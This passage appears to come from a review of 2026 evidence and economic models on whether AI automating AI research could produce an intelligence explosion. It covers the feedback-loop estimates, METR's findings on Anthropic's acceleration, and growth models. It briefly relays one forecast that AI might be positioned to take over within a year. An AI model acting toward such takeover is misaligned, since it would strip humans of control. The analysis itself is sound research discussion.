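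Competition is the main practical obstacle to slowing down. Downes (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's first essay, that Anthropic had earlier said a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Outsiders also can't easily check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company had already told investors about the delay in October. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, but evaluators can't stop a rival from going faster.

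American companies also worry about losing their lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Because a US slowdown would give Chinese companies less to copy, ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the argument that any slowdown would put China ahead, though it doesn't support a pause of many years.

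Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so favours an immediate pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, because governments might regulate badly. They would prepare now but act only if automated research passed a threshold set in advance. Their position best fits the uncertainty about whether an explosion will happen, but it relies on noticing in time that research has passed the threshold. If Lifland's estimates are even roughly right, the steps Anthropic has taken alone are far too small to stop an explosion. Long waiting periods for every leading company would slow an explosion but wouldn't prevent it.

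Local opposition to data centres could slow AI without any such plan. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion in total. Developers can often build elsewhere, so local opposition may raise costs more than it reduces the total supply of chips. Its effect on an intelligence explosion also depends on whether better algorithms need ever larger training runs, which is unresolved. If they do, blocking data centres would slow software progress too, but it would barely slow a software loop that ran well on existing chips.

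## How strong was the self-improvement loop in 2026?

By 2026, AI was clearly speeding up AI research, but it was much less clear whether the speed-up could keep compounding without more chips or human researchers. Three analyses disagreed. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. That same month, the futurist Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. In October, Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* put it almost exactly at the required strength.

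### What one point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

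The factor of 6.5 converts software efficiency into points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With the returns to research, *r*, at 1, research effort has to double before efficiency can double again. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which means each point has to raise effort by about 15%.

They estimated what a point had really been worth from a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point raised it by about 9% (the 16th root of 4 is about 1.09). At 15% per point, the same 16 points would have made research about nine times as productive. At 9%, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the next doubling takes longer than the last.

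The evidence for the 9% is weak. The fourfold figure is the median guess of 130 employees in March 2026, and according to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower. The employees were judging Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point gap ends at a different model, Opus 4.8. The calculation also treats their productivity as all of research effort, which includes computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think a point is worth more now than at the start, which would bring the loop closer to the threshold.

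The threshold is no firmer. An *r* of 1 comes from assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and the efficiency figure comes from models released up to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth, and putting them into the same equation moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in effort needed per point |
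|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate also counts improvements made after a model's initial training. If it is right and research effort only triples, 9% per point is already enough. But effort has probably grown faster since laboratories began running large numbers of coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. The finding that the loop falls short is a reasonable best guess, but changing one input would reverse it.

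### Tadepalli's two trends

Tadepalli uses past trends instead of staff surveys to estimate two returns, one for capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and one for efficiency (AI's output per unit of computing power). Both must exceed 1 for growth to keep speeding up.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. The lengths of 96 METR tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. If people had to do 40% of the work, one doubling would cut that to 16% and another to about 6%. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The returns are then

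capability: (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

efficiency: 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The growth rates are continuous, so 0.69 means doubling every year. The horizon grows at 1.93, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to software rather than extra computing power. The 1.31 describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Research staff grow at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. The 0.39 reflects how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest, and would be 1 if no task could make up for another. In the second line, efficiency grows at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year.

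Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Best estimate of returns | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that explode when the inputs cover the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and a different choice of ranges would change it. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

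Efficiency growth is also the input the sources disagree on most. One estimate, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is a 3.2-fold gain each year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is about 9% a year. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the price figures in April 2024. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both returns were high.

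### Naam's larger gap

Naam starts with how little research AI can do without help. OpenAI found that its models, working on their own, completed 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and each had that chance of success, AI would complete all ten without help only 22% of the time. OpenAI's models could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, whereas METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks with the same reliability on METR's own tests. Naam accepts that the tasks aren't alike, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

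This is also a problem for Tadepalli's capability estimate. The model uses only the growth rate of the horizon, so a short horizon on real research wouldn't matter if it were growing as fast as METR's. But OpenAI's result for July was similar to its average for the first seven months of the year, whereas a doubling every 131 days should have put July well above that average. Seven months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but they suggest that capability may be growing more slowly in real research than on benchmarks.

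Naam also argues that returns are diminishing and that progress requires growing amounts of computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain has required more research spending. Noahpinion discusses their work in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

By Cunningham and colleagues' equation, if the loop had to be five to ten times stronger, as Naam's estimate implies, each point on the index would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and 16 points would have raised effort 1.3- to 1.6-fold. The fourfold survey figure implies a shortfall of less than twofold. Much of the difference between the two views could therefore depend on how far one trusts researchers' reports of their own productivity.

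Those reports warrant caution. In a METR survey in May 2026, technical workers typically said that AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. METR's February 2026 update on its experiments with software developers found smaller effects. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. When some of the same developers took part again later, AI made tasks take 18% less time, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the later experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

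These experiments make an uplift near Naam's range plausible for ordinary programming. They are weaker evidence about leading laboratories, which have better models and far more computing power. Naam's claim and the 9% from Cunningham and colleagues both concern the loop's present strength, whereas Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if recent trends continued. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and become strong enough later, as AI takes over more of the work.

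### What the laboratories reported

Later evidence undercuts Naam's further argument that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI had raised the pace by roughly 70%.

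Earlier data had been too limited to show this. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large training run. METR could include models that Anthropic hadn't released. TheZvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

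METR's result is the best evidence that the loop had begun to matter, but its range for the true speed-up is wide, at 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Even a true doubling of pace doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because a weak loop can make research twice as fast and then add less and less.

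Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would be met as long as the new model scored less than about five points higher than the old one. But METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR had similarly criticized a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

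The amount of code is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. METR calculated in July that, if coding had taken half their time, research output would rise 2.8-fold (the square root of eight) under one standard formula. But this assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

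Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly by dividing its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI has automated each. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Naam points out that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none entirely on its own. These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up the project as a whole.

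OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The figure shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers took up AI, but it doesn't measure how much they gained from it. It could also mean that research effort grew much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If it did, and efficiency didn't also grow faster than they assumed, their equation implies that the returns to research are lower than 1.

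Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen steadily, but progress might have slowed without AI if ideas were getting harder to find. In late November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This is weaker evidence than the October measurements because it is a manager's judgement in an interview, given without figures.

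In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than any other factor to recent growth in capability. This supports one link in the loop, from algorithms to better models, but doesn't show how many of those algorithms AI discovered. Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, so his statement gives little support to the idea that progress would continue without more chips.

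### How long acceleration takes to detect

Even perfect records might not reveal an intelligence explosion quickly. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) imagine an observer who sees every useful idea in AI research as it arrives. The observer knows the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. They must decide, with at most a 5% chance of error, whether ideas are arriving at a constant average rate, with software improving exponentially, or whether each idea makes the next one come sooner.

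Luck makes this hard, because a short wait for the next idea could come from acceleration or chance. The table assumes an *r* of 1.39 and an initial software doubling time of about 4.5 months. It shows when the observer could decide whether progress was accelerating, and how much time would then remain before the model reached infinity.

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Growth in software by then | Average time to decide | Average time left |
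|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

If progress comes from many small ideas, an observer can compare many waiting times between them, so luck averages out. If it comes in a few large jumps, most of the explosion is over before the evidence is clear. If each idea accelerated progress half as much, the observer would need roughly 60% more ideas for equally clear evidence.

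These are illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers have a harder job because they don't know the starting rate and see occasional new AI models instead of individual ideas. They also see figures that measure activity rather than discoveries, such as OpenAI's count of 3.1 days of agent running time for every human working day. But observers inside a laboratory could use evidence that the model leaves out, such as experiments that compare research with and without AI.

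A real change of pace may also fit neither of the two histories. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models. A new method like that could raise the pace once without causing further acceleration. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic makes an unchanged pace unlikely, but it can't distinguish a one-time increase from acceleration that will continue.

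Waiting for proof is therefore risky. Suppose each idea doubles efficiency, and governments need 12 months to prepare a response. According to Li and colleagues, governments would have to begin while software still took at least 5.6 months to double to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In the example, software already doubles faster than that at the start. But the wait could be very long if *r* is only just above 1. With a range of about 0.7 to 2.1 for *r*, and counting only the cases above 1, the middle estimate of the wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it exceeds five years.

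### Forecasts

So far, forecasters have tended to expect too little acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

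Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, a forecast repeated in Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. Clark has inside knowledge, but he also has a stake in a company whose value depends on rapid progress. After METR's report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also relays a more alarming forecast from Paul Christiano, who thought AI might be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

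One reason to expect rapid change, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to outstanding within a few years. In both fields, researchers can check the results, and many gains come from persistence and from combining known ideas. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would also do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for small improvements that a quick test can confirm. It is weaker where checking an idea takes a large training run, and OpenAI's 15-minute horizon suggests that much everyday research was still unlike a mathematics problem.

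Ege Erdil, who helped produce some of the estimates of *r*, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Clark and Erdil could both be right, since an AI system might build its successor by 2028 even if each further improvement is harder than the last. Naam similarly expects AI to eventually improve itself unaided, but not to accelerate to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

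## How would automated research change economic growth?

Since the demographic transition, extra output has no longer produced extra researchers, but computers that do research could restore that link. An economy that became 10% richer could buy 10% more of them, and their discoveries would make it richer still. This economic feedback loop is slower than the loop inside AI research, which needs no extra chips.

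Economies already have a weak feedback loop between output and investment. Suppose 40% of all income goes to the owners of machines and buildings and 60% goes to workers. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. If investment keeps pace, the economy soon has 1% more machines and buildings, which raise output by another 0.4%. Investment from that extra output adds 0.16%, and so on. The total gain is about 1.7%, and then growth stops until technology improves again. Each round is smaller than the last because there are no extra workers to use the extra machines. Automation raises the 40% share, and if it reached 100%, the rounds would not shrink.

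### From a one-time gain to a singularity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats both research and the production of goods as collections of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Depending on the model's assumptions, the effect of automation can range from a one-time increase in output to infinite output.

| What machines take over | Further assumption | Effect on growth |
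|---|---|---|
| Some research tasks, once | The remaining human tasks limit the rest | A one-time gain in output, then the old growth rate |
| Some research tasks, once | More of one task can always make up for less of another | Permanently faster, but steady |
| The same fraction of the remaining research tasks every year | The remaining human tasks limit the rest | Faster and steady while this continues |
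| All production of goods | Technology improves at a steady rate | The growth rate rises forever but stays finite |
| All research | Ideas get harder to find slowly enough | Singular |

In the third case, growth can continue even if the number of researchers never rises. When machines take over half of the tasks that humans still do, twice as many of the same 1,000 researchers can work on each task that is left. Effective research effort therefore keeps growing, as it does now when more people go into research.

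As an example of the fourth case, suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, machines worth $100 make $50 of goods a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows 5% a year. If technology also improves 2% a year, output grows 7%. After 35 years, better technology has doubled what each machine makes, and output grows 17% a year. After another 35 years, it grows 37% a year.

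If researchers never duplicate one another's work, the singular case requires β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, to be below 1. For the economy as a whole, β is about 3.1 (the inverse of Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32), so automating research in general is far from sufficient by itself. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point by comparing research to fishing, where AI might be a better fisherman but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

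A singularity doesn't require full automation of production or research, provided that more of one task can always make up for less of another. It requires a strong enough feedback loop, in which better technology leads to more machines and more machines lead to better technology. Suppose machines do half of the tasks in both production and research. A 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to 2% more machines, and if β is only 0.5, those machines eventually improve technology by another 2%. Each round of improvement is twice as large as the one before, so growth explodes. If β is 3.1, the second improvement is only 0.32%, and the loop fades. At that value of β, even if machines did all the research, they would need to do about 68% of the work of producing goods before the loop could sustain itself.

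The published proof of this condition contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected, but the condition is correct. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a neater proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025.

### Automating production or automating research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares a wider range of growth models. It finds that automating production would speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating only research could have a modest or extreme effect.

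If robots can do every job, including building robots, output no longer depends on the number of workers. If the robots double their number each year, output also doubles each year, even without new inventions. If they keep getting better at building robots, their number might double in the first year and triple in the second. Scarce natural resources would slow this down, but perhaps not much at first. If land and other resources earned 5% of income, technology that improved by 1% a year would support steady output growth of 20% a year. When machines earn a third of income and workers earn the rest, the same progress supports growth of only 1.5% a year.

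Suppose machines take over research but production still needs people. Each discovery raises output, which pays for more research machines, but the next discovery is harder. If the returns to research, *r*, are one third, long-run productivity growth rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With the population growing 1% a year, productivity growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, which would be hard to notice.

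Growth could be much faster before it settled. By one estimate of the human brain's computing power, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. The world has about that many human researchers, and the stock of chips had been doubling roughly every ten months. By Trammell and Korinek's numbers, a tenfold rise in research effort would roughly double productivity directly, and roughly triple it once the extra output had funded more research. During this period, researchers might also discover how to automate production, which would make the faster growth permanent.

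The figure of one third may also be too low for AI. As research has expanded, it has probably recruited people of lower average ability, so extra researchers look less useful than they would if all were equally able. After correcting for ability, the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu put *r* at about 0.6. An AI company can avoid this decline in ability by copying its best model. AI researchers could also share what they know much faster than people can, or combine more ideas at once. But if discoveries depend on information that comes only from using technology in the real world, even millions of highly capable AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for it.

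We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from past growth. The record would therefore also fit a world in which ideas don't get harder to find and extra researchers barely help, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. In that world, automation would raise growth only up to a ceiling. Past growth alone can't distinguish this world from one in which ideas do get harder to find, although the two imply very different futures.

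Companies might also invest less in innovation as it speeds up, because an inventor profits from an invention only until somebody replaces it with a better one. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, every invention takes two steps, and machines can do only the first. As machines speed up that step, each invention stays profitable for a shorter time, so companies invest less in the human step, and growth can fall. This objection is serious where research relies on private profit, but weaker where governments pay for research or where one company owns both the old invention and the new one.

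### The explosion condition

Most of these models treat research as one activity. But ideas get harder to find much more slowly in some fields than in others, and the fields that supply AI labour are among the most productive. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore separate research on AI software, research on computer hardware and research on everything else. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense of heading for a singularity, if

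fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Share of workers' tasks in producing goods and services that AI has taken over | Chosen for each case |
| fS, fH, fA | The same share in software research, hardware research and all other research | Chosen for each case |
| βS | How quickly ideas get harder to find in software research | About 1 |
| βH | The same for hardware research | 0.2 |
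| βA | The same for all other research | 3.1 |
| 1 − α | Share of income that goes to workers | About 0.6 |

The amount of AI labour in this economy depends on how much money people spend on chips, how much computing power a dollar buys and how efficiently software uses it. The condition comes from following a 1% rise in AI labour round the loop, with the number of people fixed:

- **Production.** If AI does a share fY of the workers' tasks, total labour in effect grows by fY%. Output, and with it the money for chips, eventually rises by the same percentage.
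- **Software research.** Effort rises by fS%, which eventually makes software fS/βS% more efficient.
- **Hardware research.** Effort rises by fH%, so a dollar eventually buys fH/βH% more computing power.
- **Other research.** Technology improves by fA/βA%. Output then rises by more than this, because better technology also pays for more machines. Dividing by the labour share accounts for those extra rounds, just as 1% became 1.7% in the earlier example.

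The sum of the four effects is the further growth in AI labour that the original 1% eventually causes. If the sum is 0.5, each round of growth is half as large as the one before, and the process dies away. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Production | Software | Hardware | Other research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
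| 16.7% of software and hardware research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% of software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% of other research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

The first four rows are close to the threshold of 1. When AI does all software research and nothing else, the outcome depends entirely on whether βS is slightly below or above 1. The fifth row matches Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating ordinary research isn't enough. With Ekerdt and Wu's higher estimate of *r*, though, that row would also be about 1.

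The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, mainly because of hardware. Without the software and hardware terms, AI would have to automate 65% of all tasks. The estimate of βH comes from the history of computer chips, whose efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the number of researchers grew a fifth as fast. That ratio gives an *r* of 5, and βH is its inverse, 0.2.

That division attributes all progress in chips to chip researchers. Advances in other industries probably contributed, in which case the researchers' own efforts achieved less than the calculation implies. *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"* (Luk, 2025), a response to an earlier version of the paper, shows that lowering *r* for hardware from 5 to 2 raises the threshold from 13% to about 22%. Luk, of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, also doubts that returns will stay at their past levels.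 Halving the returns to software research raises the threshold only to about 14%.

Growth would rise slowly at first as AI took over more tasks, then steeply. If each round of gains is half as large as the one before, the total is twice the original gain, but if each is nine tenths as large, the total is ten times the original. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists' own summary of the paper, estimates that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate, and 8% is already more than halfway to the threshold for explosive growth. An economy could therefore be close to an explosion while growth still looked fairly ordinary.

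Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 is not directly comparable with these percentages. People supervised that work, whereas a task counts as automated here only if more computers can replace more people. Even if the whole 26% counted and every other AI company had reached the same level, software would add only 0.26 to the sum, and AI would still have to take over about 15% of hardware research to reach the threshold.

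The condition also helps explain why economists' forecasts differ so much. Luk asks how a 13% threshold can be consistent with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by only 0.7% over ten years. Trammell and Korinek point out that this is partly because Acemoglu and many others focus on AI's effect on production rather than research. This focus leaves out the loops that make up most of the sum in the table's first row.

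### A singularity within six years

In the paper's most dramatic simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Davidson and colleagues set the other inputs to match recent trends in AI progress, and output becomes infinite within six years. The sum in this simulation is 1.33. The software loop alone contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold, and automating 5% of the other tasks adds 0.33.

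Output can't become infinite, so the simulated date shows how steeply growth would rise before the model stopped applying. On the simplest singular curve, the growth rate doubles whenever the time left halves. Over six years, growth would reach twice its starting rate after three years, six times after five, and 72 times with a month to go. The first few years are therefore much more believable than the last few months. The simulation doesn't predict a calendar date, because the six years start when AI has taken over all software research, which had not happened by late 2026.

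The result depends heavily on βS. The table varies only the returns to software research, which equal 1/βS here, and keeps AI's share outside software at 5%.

| Returns to software research | Sum with software alone | Sum with 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

There is no singularity if the returns are below about 0.67. Eth and Davidson's range for software, 0.5 to 2, spans that threshold. Ho and Whitfill's correction for the chips that experiments need would put the returns at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, too low for automating 5% of everything else to produce a singularity. Returns of 0.8 would still lead to a singularity, but a later one. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity.

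The simulation also has no penalty for parallel work (λ is 1), which affects the date but not the threshold. If λ and β both halved in every field, growth would take about twice as long to speed up from the same starting rate. With λ at 0.4, as in *GATE*, a six-year delay would become about 15 years. The delay could be even longer, because the starting rate would probably be lower too. A hundredfold increase in research labour speeds up discovery 100 times if λ is 1, but only about six times if it is 0.4.

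Delays in making chips and building data centres would push the date back further and, according to Ord's result, rule out an actual singularity. So six years looks more like a fast case than a central estimate.

Other economists forecast much slower growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes from Anthropic's research institute, where Anton Korinek, a co-author of the six-year simulation, now works. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but think the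 economy will respond only after long and unpredictable delays. Estimates of the economic loop's strength still rest largely on judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues list measuring that strength among the work still to be done.

The most important simplification in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is the assumption that enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work on the tasks AI can't do. If it can't, each addition to the AI workforce adds less than the one before, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to compensate.

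## Could tasks that stay hard to automate hold growth down?

More AI work can't always make up for a shortage of human work. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had become brittle in the cold, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring theory of economic development after that seal. In weak-link theories like this one, the scarcest or least reliable task limits the value of all the others. An economy with extraordinary AI might likewise grow slowly because of the tasks that AI can't do.

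### What would free software be worth?

How much weak links limit output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks instead of between labour and computing power. If tasks are complements (σ below 1), making one of them free raises output only by roughly that task's share of the economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of software, which is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. People could run any program they liked, but they would still need food, housing and nursing care.

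Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the gain:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks that become free. The table shows how large the economy would be as a multiple of its old size.

| σ | Free software (2% of GDP) | Free cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Free work on 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
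| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones's 2% corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that value, free software would add less than 1% to output, and free cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour, would add 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones's journal article also gives a 19% gain, but from AI replacing half of all economic inputs, which fits a σ of about 0.2.

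The 19% figure in effect assumes that people whose work AI takes over stop working, because the formula holds output in the remaining tasks fixed. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, twice as many people would do those jobs, and output would rise by about 48% at a σ of 0.3. Spread over ten years, a 19% gain adds 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth and a 48% gain adds about four, which are large but temporary increases.

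Jones and Tonetti's most direct evidence for a low σ is the history of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income earned by computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. They also cite studies of how easily machines replace workers in general, which mostly put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. But older computers couldn't do most human tasks at any price. The evidence therefore shows that cheap computing was a poor substitute for other work, but it doesn't show how many kinds of work AI will eventually be able to do.

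### Why fast progress stops mattering

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would change jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. As slowly improving work takes up a growing share of spending, fast progress elsewhere has less effect on overall growth.

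Suppose machines do half of an economy's work by value and improve 10% a year, while people do the other half and improve 1% a year. With a σ of 0.5, growth fades like this:

| Year | Share of spending on machine tasks | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.1% |

The machines improve just as fast in year 50 as in year 0. To keep growth up, they would have to take over more of the human tasks.

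### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this for the US economy since 1950. They studied total factor productivity, which is the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain. In their model,

productivity growth = human and other progress + machines' share of income × machines' lead

The lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For private business, productivity grew 1.2% a year and machines earned 35% of income.

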